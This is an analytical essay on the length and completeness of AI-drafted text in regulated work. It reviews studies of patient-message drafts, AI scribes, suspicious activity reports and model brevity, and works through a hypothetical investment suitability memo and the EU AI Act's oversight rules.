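Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, tested AI-drafted replies at UC San Diego Health. Of 52 volunteer doctors, a randomly chosen 25 got the drafts immediately and the other 27 got them three weeks later. Another 70 doctors in the same departments served as a comparison group. Across 10,679 replies, having the drafts made replies 17.9% longer and increased the time doctors spent reading before replying by 21.8%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance.

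Among the doctors who got the drafts first, the median reading time per message rose from 26 seconds to 31. Their median reply grew from 214 characters to 304 in the first three weeks, then fell to 276 in the next three. These figures include replies for which the doctor ignored the draft, so the drafts that doctors used probably lengthened replies by more than 17.9%.

Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that the added text may have been personal touches that patients value. But some of the text the model drafted was clearly unnecessary. One patient wrote that a knee had recovered but an elbow hurt. The model's 103-word draft said the patient might need an X-ray or physical therapy and explained where to find test results that did not exist yet. The doctor kept only the sentence about the knee and sent a 59-word reply that recommended an examination before any X-ray.

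In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. GPT-4 drafted replies to the 919 messages the clinicians answered. The table groups the replies by how the clinician used the draft and gives the median for each group.

| | Started from a blank reply | Opened the draft, kept under 10% | Kept 10% or more |
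|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the draft | 49 | 50 | 53 |
| Words sent | 34 | 37 | 54 |
| Seconds before starting the reply | 34 | 54 | 53 |
| Seconds writing | 88 | 100 | 74 |
| Total seconds | 157 | 171 | 153 |

When clinicians started from a blank reply, they sent 34 words, while the model's drafts for the same messages had 49, about 44% more. Clinicians who kept part of a draft sent replies about as long as the draft. The drafts may have made these replies longer, but the clinicians chose which drafts to use and may have kept them mainly when a message called for a longer answer.

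Keeping a draft was associated with 14 fewer seconds of writing and 19 more seconds of reading, and total time hardly differed. Surprisingly, clinicians who kept part of the draft did not take longer to read the long ones. Their median time before starting the reply was 55 seconds for the longest messages and 56 for the shortest. Editing took 145 seconds for the longest and 43 for the shortest, so they may have skimmed the long drafts or checked them while editing. Reading time in these logs is therefore an incomplete measure of the effort of checking.

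Unused drafts can also take up time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health workers in New York, who used AI-drafted replies 19.4% of the time. Using a draft cut turnaround time by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. The researchers estimate that reading the draft as well as the message adds 135% to the reading time, or 27 seconds for a message that takes 20 seconds to read. That is more than using a draft saves. The researchers could not tell how often clinicians read the drafts they didn't use.

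Other hospitals have had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own messages and that time savings were inconsistent. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024) found no change in reading or writing time, but users reported less burden and emotional exhaustion, perhaps because editing a draft is less tiring than writing one.

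Patients have to read the extra text too. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians rated replies by AI and by health professionals. They rated the AI replies as more empathetic. However, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-generated messages to patients on par with clinicians*, the AI replies were 38% longer and written at an eighth-grade reading level, compared with a sixth-grade level for the health professionals' replies. A physician who likes the fuller reply may therefore send one that is harder for a patient with limited English to use.

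Most of these drafts came from models that are now old. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, compared with 4.27 for a hospital-run system using GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for one using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need less editing, but nobody timed the editing. Better drafts could save time where the earlier ones did not, especially if they are short. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a researcher reports that physicians estimate a time saving of about 25% on shorter messages, and warns that longer drafts can contain incorrect information.

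### Visit notes written from recordings

An AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts a note of the visit, which the clinician edits and signs. Scribes have a better record of saving time than draft replies do, and they don't always make notes longer.

In *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, Stults, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared the records of 92 clinicians at Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, from the three months before and after they got an AI scribe. The average progress note grew 5%, from 5,683 characters to 5,961, while time spent on notes fell from 6.2 minutes per appointment to 5.3. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not rule out the effects of other changes over those months. Sutter had also picked the participants, who included clinical leaders and enthusiasts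 for medical software.

In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) examined 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department, 18% of which involved an AI scribe. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that notes written with a scribe were 690 characters shorter and took doctors 73 fewer seconds during the shift, but nine more seconds after it.

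The doctors at Stanford decided visit by visit whether to use the scribe, and used it more with younger and less seriously ill patients, who need shorter notes. If easier patients explained all the time saved, the doctors should also have spent less time on other computer work for them, such as ordering tests. Preiksaitis and colleagues found little difference in that other work, which makes it more likely that the scribe itself saved time. This finding is weaker evidence that the scribe made the notes shorter.

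Clinicians' notes were often too long before AI, partly because clinicians could easily copy text from earlier notes. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 315,242 notes from 14 emergency departments. An estimated 9.4% of AI-assisted notes contained copied text, compared with 18.3% of other notes. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters when they used an AI scribe. However, when the researchers compared each clinician's AI-assisted notes with the same clinician's other notes, editing time was about the same. They did not check whether the AI-assisted notes were accurate.

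In a smaller emergency department study, the drafts were too short for the clinicians who used them. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026) covers 248 notes, with a median draft of 168 words. The clinicians added a median of 50 words and deleted none.

Developers can also adapt a model to write briefly. In *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), summaries from a model trained for eye clinics averaged 330 characters, while the doctors' summaries averaged 501. Doctors took 54 seconds to correct an AI summary, and the researchers estimated that typing their own would take the doctors 110 seconds. That estimate is based on typing speed, so it leaves out time spent deciding what to write.

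Randomized trials give the firmest evidence on how AI scribes affect time. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. Nabla reduced time in notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference. A second trial found a reduction of about 22 minutes a day (0.36 hours) with no loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

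*Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* (2025) combined 17 studies and found that AI tools reduced documentation time overall. But the results varied widely, and their pattern raises the possibility that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

None of this is good evidence about length bias in reward models, because the length of a scribe's note depends on what the patient and clinician talked about, the hospital's template and the vendor's instructions, as well as on the model's training. A wordy model could produce a short note if the template has few sections.

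### How a line in a record persists

A bank compliance officer can ignore most of a chatbot's nine-page answer and never open it again, but a medical note stays in the patient's file. Clinicians may later use it to choose a treatment, insurers to decide what to pay for, and courts to establish what happened.

At Sutter, the average note grew by 278 characters, or about 46 words, which take around 12 seconds to read at 230 words a minute. The clinician saved about 54 seconds. If five people later read the whole note, they would together spend an extra minute, slightly more than the clinician saved. The total may be lower because many readers will only skim, but this rough estimate leaves out the time spent looking for the one relevant line.

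Errors can do more harm than the extra reading. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes from UC Irvine. Of the 713 passages clinicians edited, 40% involved details of tests, procedures or orders, and 27% involved medication. In one example, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. Clinicians also expressed more doubt about some diagnoses, changing "due to" to "likely due to". They cut repetition and details irrelevant to the visit.

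Guo and colleagues included only notes that clinicians had edited and did not check which version was correct, so they could not measure how often scribes make mistakes. They are concerned that a wrong detail in an otherwise plausible note is hard for a later reader to spot and may spread if someone copies it into the next note. A later reader might also assume that a long note reflects a thorough examination, much as the conference reviewers gave padded peer reviews higher scores.

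A long note can still leave out something important. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six products, and every one omitted something at least once. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), researchers staged visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes, such as leaving out a patient's remark about not hearing well. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes, and the other carried 12. These tests were small and simulated, but they involve errors that a clinician may be unable to catch by reading the draft, such as the omission of a remark the interpreter never translated.

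Because clinicians are responsible for what they sign, a good draft may save them less time than its quality suggests. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) had three physicians review AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They changed only about 8% of the text and rated the drafts as close to the quality of their own work, but did not report a significant time saving. The paper attributes this to the physicians having to verify everything, including the text they left unchanged. With only three reviewers, the result is tentative. If it holds more widely, cutting unnecessary text could save more time than making a long draft slightly more accurate.

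### Suspicious activity reports

Banks must report transactions that may involve crime to the authorities. In the United States, they file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. In Australia, they file similar reports with AUSTRAC, the financial crime regulator.

Banks had a reason to report too much even before they had language models. A regulator can fine a bank heavily for failing to file a report, while filing an unnecessary one has little downside for the bank beyond the work of writing it. In mid-2017, AUSTRAC took action against Commonwealth Bank over more than 50,000 breaches of the law, including 149 missing reports. Reports to AUSTRAC then rose by 258%, partly because banks afraid of billion-dollar fines were filing unnecessary ones, according to i-AML's *Banks bury AUSTRAC in junk reports*.

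Cheaper drafting makes this incentive stronger. A bank trying only to minimize its own costs would file whenever:

chance of a penalty for not filing × size of the penalty > cost of the report

Suppose a bank faces a $100,000 penalty for not filing a report that costs $200 to write by hand (all numbers are invented). The bank would file if the chance of a penalty were above 0.2%, or 1 in 500. If a model reduced the cost to $20, the bank would file if the chance were above 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. This calculation leaves out the investigators' time. The number of reports would grow even if every report were accurate and brief.

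Investigators already have more reports than they can read closely. Horton, a criminal investigator at the US Internal Revenue Service, said of this problem, "If everything is important, then nothing is important." In large districts, the agency's criminal investigators download thousands of reports each month, according to an article on Mondaq.

According to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it*, AUSTRAC officials met several Australian banks to urge more careful use of AI and privately reprimanded one major bank. Katie Miller, the agency's deputy chief executive, said it did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, to cause a surge in US filings.

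These warnings do not measure how many reports AI has written or how long they are. The official US totals alone would not answer the question. Thomson Reuters notes that follow-up and amended reports add about 20% to the count but do not appear in analyses of trends. A few large banks also account for most filings, so a policy change at one of them could look like a national trend.

US regulators have tried to reduce the pressure to file and write too much. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, FinCEN and four other federal agencies published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports on October 8, 2025, partly to reduce unnecessary filings. Banks do not have to document a decision not to file, and if they choose to, "a short, concise statement" will usually be enough, PYMNTS reports. The agencies have in effect told compliance officers how much they need to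 write when they decide against filing. A nine-page memo would far exceed that, whether a person or a language model wrote it. However, the answers do not change the law, so a cautious bank may keep writing long explanations to protect itself.

Auditing standards generally require enough documentation for an experienced auditor who had no part in the work to understand what the team did and why it reached its conclusions. A model could add many pages to an audit file, but a fluent description of a check is not evidence that anyone carried it out. An audit firm could find out whether AI makes these files longer by comparing files from before and after it adopted AI, as Stults and colleagues did with medical notes.

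### When a fuller record protects people

An extra paragraph wastes some time, but a missing allergy or an unreported transfer can do serious harm, so it can make sense to accept some excess length to reduce the chance of omitting something important. One clinician quoted in *Evaluation of Socio-Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026) said, "I would rather remove extra information than overlook something important." Others said that AI scribes caught details they might have forgotten. These are opinions, but the emergency clinicians who added 50 words to a typical AI note and deleted none evidently thought the drafts included too little.

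The best example of extra length being useful comes from letters asking insurers to approve a treatment. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) compared letters by several models. GPT-4o's averaged 372 words and scored well on the main criteria, while Claude's were 64% longer, at about 610 words. The additional text was substantive. GPT-4o's letters left out clinical trial citations, references to regulatory approval, arguments about avoided costs and plans for monitoring the patient, all of which can be useful in a real application.

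It is still uncertain whether those additions help patients, because the researchers did not test whether insurers approve longer letters more often. They suggest that a thorough letter might prompt fewer requests for more information. If so, the extra 240 words could save the doctor and the insurer time, and the patient might start treatment sooner.

In finance, too little reporting can be as serious a problem as too much. AUSTRAC found that 98% of Australian wealth management businesses filed no suspicious matter reports in 2025, and three businesses filed nearly two-thirds of the industry's total. A tool that made reporting easier could help the businesses that file nothing, even if it also encouraged large banks to file too much. A report that isn't useful at first can become useful later. According to AAT Comment's *SARs Reporter Booklet highlights*, the UK's National Crime Agency says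 reports often gain value when investigators link them with other intelligence.

These findings support including specific facts, which does not always take more words. The same agency says that quality matters more than quantity, and asks for plain English, accurate and relevant details, and a clear explanation of why the activity is suspicious. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians editing AI drafts added specifics, such as a missing dose or the exact finger affected, and cut repetition. Deciding what a record can safely leave out takes judgment, as *For the record* (2026) points out in a review of medical voice technology. A clinician who doubts the model's judgment has good reason to ask for a fuller draft and then cut it, but this helps later readers only if the clinician has time to make the cuts.

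## Setting limits when models are used in regulated work

In regulated work, a named person or firm answers to a court, regulator or professional body for the result. Whoever signs a memo must decide whether it contains enough, and a model is little help with that decision. The point where the model stops writing is weak evidence that the memo is complete, and when asked "Is anything missing?", the model may suggest unnecessary additions or overlook gaps.

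The signer should decide what is enough before reading the draft, because its length can influence a judgment made afterward. People in experiments trusted longer explanations more, and conference reviewers scored padded reviews higher. Deciding beforehand also means the signer hasn't already spent the time reading the draft. The drawback is that the signer knows less about the case beforehand, so any limit has to allow for facts that turn up later.

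A list of required content also makes omissions easier to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, and guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, so a clean result does not show that a note is complete.

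### Limits to set before drafting

The signer can start by writing down the decision the text must inform. "Should we recommend this fund to this client?" rules out far more material than "Tell me about this fund". But a document often informs several decisions, so the signer also needs to name later readers, such as a supervisor investigating a complaint.

A length budget is easy to state and check. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists explicit word counts and maximums among the good strategies for controlling length, but models follow such limits unevenly. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for research reports of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max averaged 1,198 words and GLM 5.2 averaged 1,496. Gemma 4 31B averaged 643 words without a target and 1,035 with one. A budget should be a maximum, because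 a target can lengthen answers that were already short.

Cutting a text off at the limit is riskier than having someone shorten it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a model that kept a running summary of a user's preferences. As the summary grew, a line about a skincare brand moved from 40% of the way through to 93%. When the summary exceeded its word limit, the system cut off the end, including that line. A medical summary could lose a patient's allergy in the same way.

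The signer can also require that each passage either change the decision or meet a stated duty. This removes background that is accurate but unnecessary. However, someone has to read a passage before rejecting it, so the test saves time mainly for later readers. The test may also remove needed facts when two matter only in combination, because neither seems necessary alone. It can also leave in unneeded text, since a cautious compliance department can probably find a duty to justify almost any paragraph.

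Another limit comes from the reviewers' time:

documents per week = reviewers' minutes per week / (reading time + number of claims × minutes per claim)

Suppose a firm's reviewers have 1,200 minutes a week and need three minutes to check a claim (all numbers invented). A 600-word memo with 12 claims takes four minutes to read and 36 to check, so they can review 30 such memos a week. An 1,800-word memo with 45 claims takes 147 minutes in total, so they can review only eight. If the firm produces more than that, some claims will go out unchecked. The cap makes this visible, but it can also delay urgent work, and staff may get around it by packing several claims into one sentence.

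Before adopting a tool, a firm can test it on the firm's own past tasks by comparing its answers with the shortest sufficient ones, much as YapBench did with chatbots. Experienced staff would write these short answers and list the facts each must contain, without seeing the tool's answers. They could then measure how much longer the tool's answers are and which required facts they omit. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has a similar rule for medical answers, under which graders separate mandatory safety requirements from useful but nonessential caveats before viewing any responses.

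Small tests can miss rare omissions. A tool that leaves out nothing essential in 30 tasks could still have a serious omission rate of nearly 10%, because a tool with a 9.5% rate would pass all 30 about one time in 20 (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Staff may also disagree about what is sufficient, and the results may no longer apply once the vendor updates the model.

### A suitability memo from request to signature

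An investment adviser writes a suitability memo to record why a recommendation fits a particular client. In a hypothetical case, a client asks whether to put all $150,000 of their savings into a bond fund. The client needs $60,000 in 20 months for house repairs and could bear a loss of up to $20,000.

Before opening the model, the adviser writes down the decision, which is how much of the $150,000, if any, to recommend investing. The readers will be the client, the supervisor who approves the memo, and anyone who later investigates a complaint. The firm requires the memo to cover:

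- the client's goal and when they need the money
- the loss they can bear, and how much the fund could lose
- all costs, including charges for withdrawing early
- the main alternative and why the adviser rejected it

The adviser sets a maximum of 600 words and 12 claims that need checking, and gives the model these limits along with the meeting notes and the fund's documents. The adviser also asks the model to list separately, in one line each, anything it left out that could change the recommendation.

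The model returns a 640-word memo that recommends investing the full $150,000 and includes eight extra items. One of these is a 3% charge on withdrawals in the first two years, so taking out $60,000 for the repairs would cost the client $1,800. The fund could also lose 20% in a bad year, or $30,000 on the full investment, which is more than the client can bear. The adviser instead recommends investing $90,000, which would lose $18,000 in the same fall, and keeping the other $60,000 in savings.

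The model left the withdrawal charge out of the memo because of the word limit, but included it in the extra list. If the model had left it off that list too, the adviser would still have looked for a withdrawal charge in the fund's documents, because the firm's requirements name such charges.

Next the adviser deletes a general explanation of diversification and a closing summary, since neither changes the decision or meets a requirement. The memo is now under 600 words and contains 12 claims. The adviser spends 36 minutes checking them and finds that the model gave the annual fee as 0.5% when it is 0.75%. On $90,000, that is $675 a year instead of $450. The adviser then goes through the requirements, notices that the memo never explains why the client shouldn't leave everything in savings, and adds two sentences of their own reasoning.

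The supervisor then asks what the client would live on in an emergency, which neither the requirements nor the draft covered. The adviser calls the client, learns of another $40,000 at a different bank, and adds it to the memo. The memo now has 13 claims, one over the limit. The supervisor allows the exception and adds the question about emergencies to the firm's requirements. The adviser signs the memo and files it with the meeting notes, the fund's documents and the loss calculation.

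The limits made the memo quicker to check, but people still had to judge what was enough. The adviser had to recognize that the withdrawal charge mattered, and the supervisor had to think of a question that nobody had written down.

### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

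Article 14 does not mention the length or volume of output. It requires a way to halt a system, such as a "stop" button, but this does not help a reviewer judge when a memo is long enough. It specifies an amount of checking only for identifying people from biometric data, such as their faces, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That requirement has exceptions, for example in law enforcement.

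Effective oversight arguably implies a limit on volume. A credit officer who receives 60 AI-written assessments in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If each is nine pages long, reading it takes about 16 minutes, before any checking. The officer seems unlikely to be able to oversee such a system effectively, but this is an interpretation of the article, not something it states.

No firm has to comply with Article 14 yet. An amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. National Law Review reports that it moved the compliance date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator, gives the same date. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices follow in 2028. National Law Review does not list investment advice among the high-risk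 uses, so the suitability memo may fall outside the article.

The main national guidance for American lawyers is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory. The opinion suggests that a lawyer's experience with an AI tool may justify less checking of its output, yet it also calls these tools "a rapidly moving target". A commentary in National Law Review criticizes this approach, arguing that a lawyer's experience with a tool last week may not predict how reliable it is today.

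This is a good objection to relying on general familiarity. Recent tests of the same version on the same kind of task are better evidence, provided the firm repeats them after each update. This part of the opinion concerns how carefully a lawyer should check the text, not how much text to accept. In practice, though, a lawyer who must verify every claim can accept only as many as there is time to verify.

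US financial regulators have told banks that a short statement is usually enough to explain not filing a suspicious activity report, and some courts set page limits. Neither helps an adviser decide how long a suitability memo should be.

### The case for completeness

Professionals have good reason to worry more about omissions than about extra length. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

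AI summaries of hospital stays also leave out important facts. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions from 25 such summaries, and both confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the summaries.

A longer answer does not necessarily solve this. Wu and colleagues found that prompts encouraging complete recommendations improved general-purpose models but made specialized clinical tools worse. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes research in which models covered many low-stakes administrative points but often omitted critical ones, such as when to seek emergency care. It argues that points earned elsewhere should not make up for a missing critical item.

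When a firm sets length limits, it can treat required content as pass or fail. If the required facts don't fit in 600 words, the firm should allow a longer document. An optional passage is worth keeping if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the work of reading and checking it.

Suppose a paragraph costs $15 to read and check and could prevent a $50,000 loss (both numbers are invented). If it lowers the chance of that loss by 1 in 1,000, it saves $50 on average and is worth keeping. A reduction of 1 in 10,000 would save only $5, which is less than the cost of checking. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and a person who would be blamed for an omission will probably overestimate them.

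Having an expert cut the text also risks losing useful advice. Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians a set of cases and found that AI assistance improved their treatment plans. But the physicians often left out valuable recommendations the AI had made, and they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. These physicians were writing their own plans, not shortening a draft, but an adviser trimming a memo could make the same mistake.

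### What happens when models have to be brief

Instructions to be brief can make models less accurate, especially when the question contains a false assumption. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with instructions such as "Answer the question briefly". Resistance to misinformation fell significantly in 11 models, by up to 20%. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. A good answer has to explain that the story is false, but a model told to be brief may just name a country.

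Brief answers can also leave out part of what the user asked for. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) gave nine models 100 ordinary requests, with and without a reminder to be concise and avoid unnecessary elaboration. A model judge then rated each answer as full, partial or missing. The table shows results for the three commercial models.

| | Full answers without reminder | Full answers with reminder | Average tokens without reminder | Average tokens with reminder |
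|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.2% | 94.2% | 1,933 | 1,365 |
| Claude Sonnet | 90.2% | 76.8% | 310 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 54.8% | 647 | 51 |

The other six models, all small open ones, also gave fewer full answers. Most of the lost full answers became partial ones, so the models usually still responded to the request. The judge may have undervalued some short answers, although human reviewers largely agreed with it on 100 samples.

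The amount of shortening may explain part of the difference. GPT-5's output shrank by 29% with no loss of quality, while Gemini's shrank by 92% and many answers became incomplete. But these are different models, and GPT-5's token count probably includes hidden reasoning, so its visible answers may have shrunk by more or less than 29%. A firm would have to test several limits on the same model to find out when answers become too short.

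In *DRBench Pro*, Huang and colleagues scored each report on how much of a hidden set of related facts it covered. With a 1,200-word target, Qwen3.8 Max's reports became 47% shorter, and their coverage fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's reports became only 15% shorter but lost five points of coverage, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's became slightly shorter and gained about one point. The test used only 24 topics, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

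The lost coverage also may not matter to some readers. Huang and colleagues derived the facts from Wikipedia links around each topic, so a report loses points for leaving out background that an adviser might cut deliberately. Longer reports also did not always cover more. In the full test, Perplexity's research tool averaged almost 9,000 words and covered 46%, while Grok 4.5 averaged about 1,700 words and covered 51%.

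Shorter answers can also be more accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of different lengths and checked each factual claim. At 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 90.5% at 500 words. If both versions contain the same number of claims per word, the accuracy of the additional 400 words is:

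(500 × 90.5% − 100 × 94.5%) / 400 = 89.5%

Claims in the added text would therefore be wrong 10.5% of the time, nearly double the 5.5% in the short version. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy mainly to the model running out of facts it knows well. Early mistakes did little to cause later ones, since the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before when the researchers put a false date in the first sentence. GPT-4o was writing from memory, so the decline might be smaller for a model working from a client's file.

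*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. Limiting answers to 50 words on mathematics problems and 10 words on reading questions raised large models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. But Hakim tested this only on 115 problems, chosen from 1,485 because small models had done better on them than large ones. Large models' scores on those problems would probably have improved somewhat after any change to the prompt, because the selection favored problems on which they had done unusually badly. On reading comprehension, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models.

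These results suggest that shortening answers removes some weak claims but may also remove caveats, corrections and useful details. For a suitability memo, a limit based on the required content is safer than an instruction to be brief. The adviser can also exempt any warning that the request rests on a mistake. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier and none tested professional memos, so a firm still needs to test its own tool.

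### A short answer with a full file

A short answer backed by a full supporting file can serve readers who need different things. The client can read 600 words, while someone investigating a complaint can consult the meeting notes, the fund's documents and the calculation. This works best when the file contains original documents, because then nobody has to check a model's account of them.

Moving detail from the short answer to a separate file does not help when the reader needs that detail to act. Disclosing a withdrawal charge only in the file does not warn the client, and a doctor in an emergency needs to see a severe allergy immediately. Moving arguments to attachments also saves little time in court if the judge has to rule on all of them. Someone still has to choose what goes in the short answer, and Wu and colleagues' physicians lost valuable recommendations at that step.

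A further problem arises if the adviser also files a long background report that a model wrote and nobody checked. The more unchecked claims the report contains, the more likely it is to include an error. A correct claim could be just as awkward, because if the report warned of a risk that later cost the client money, the firm would have to explain why it kept the warning on file without reading it.
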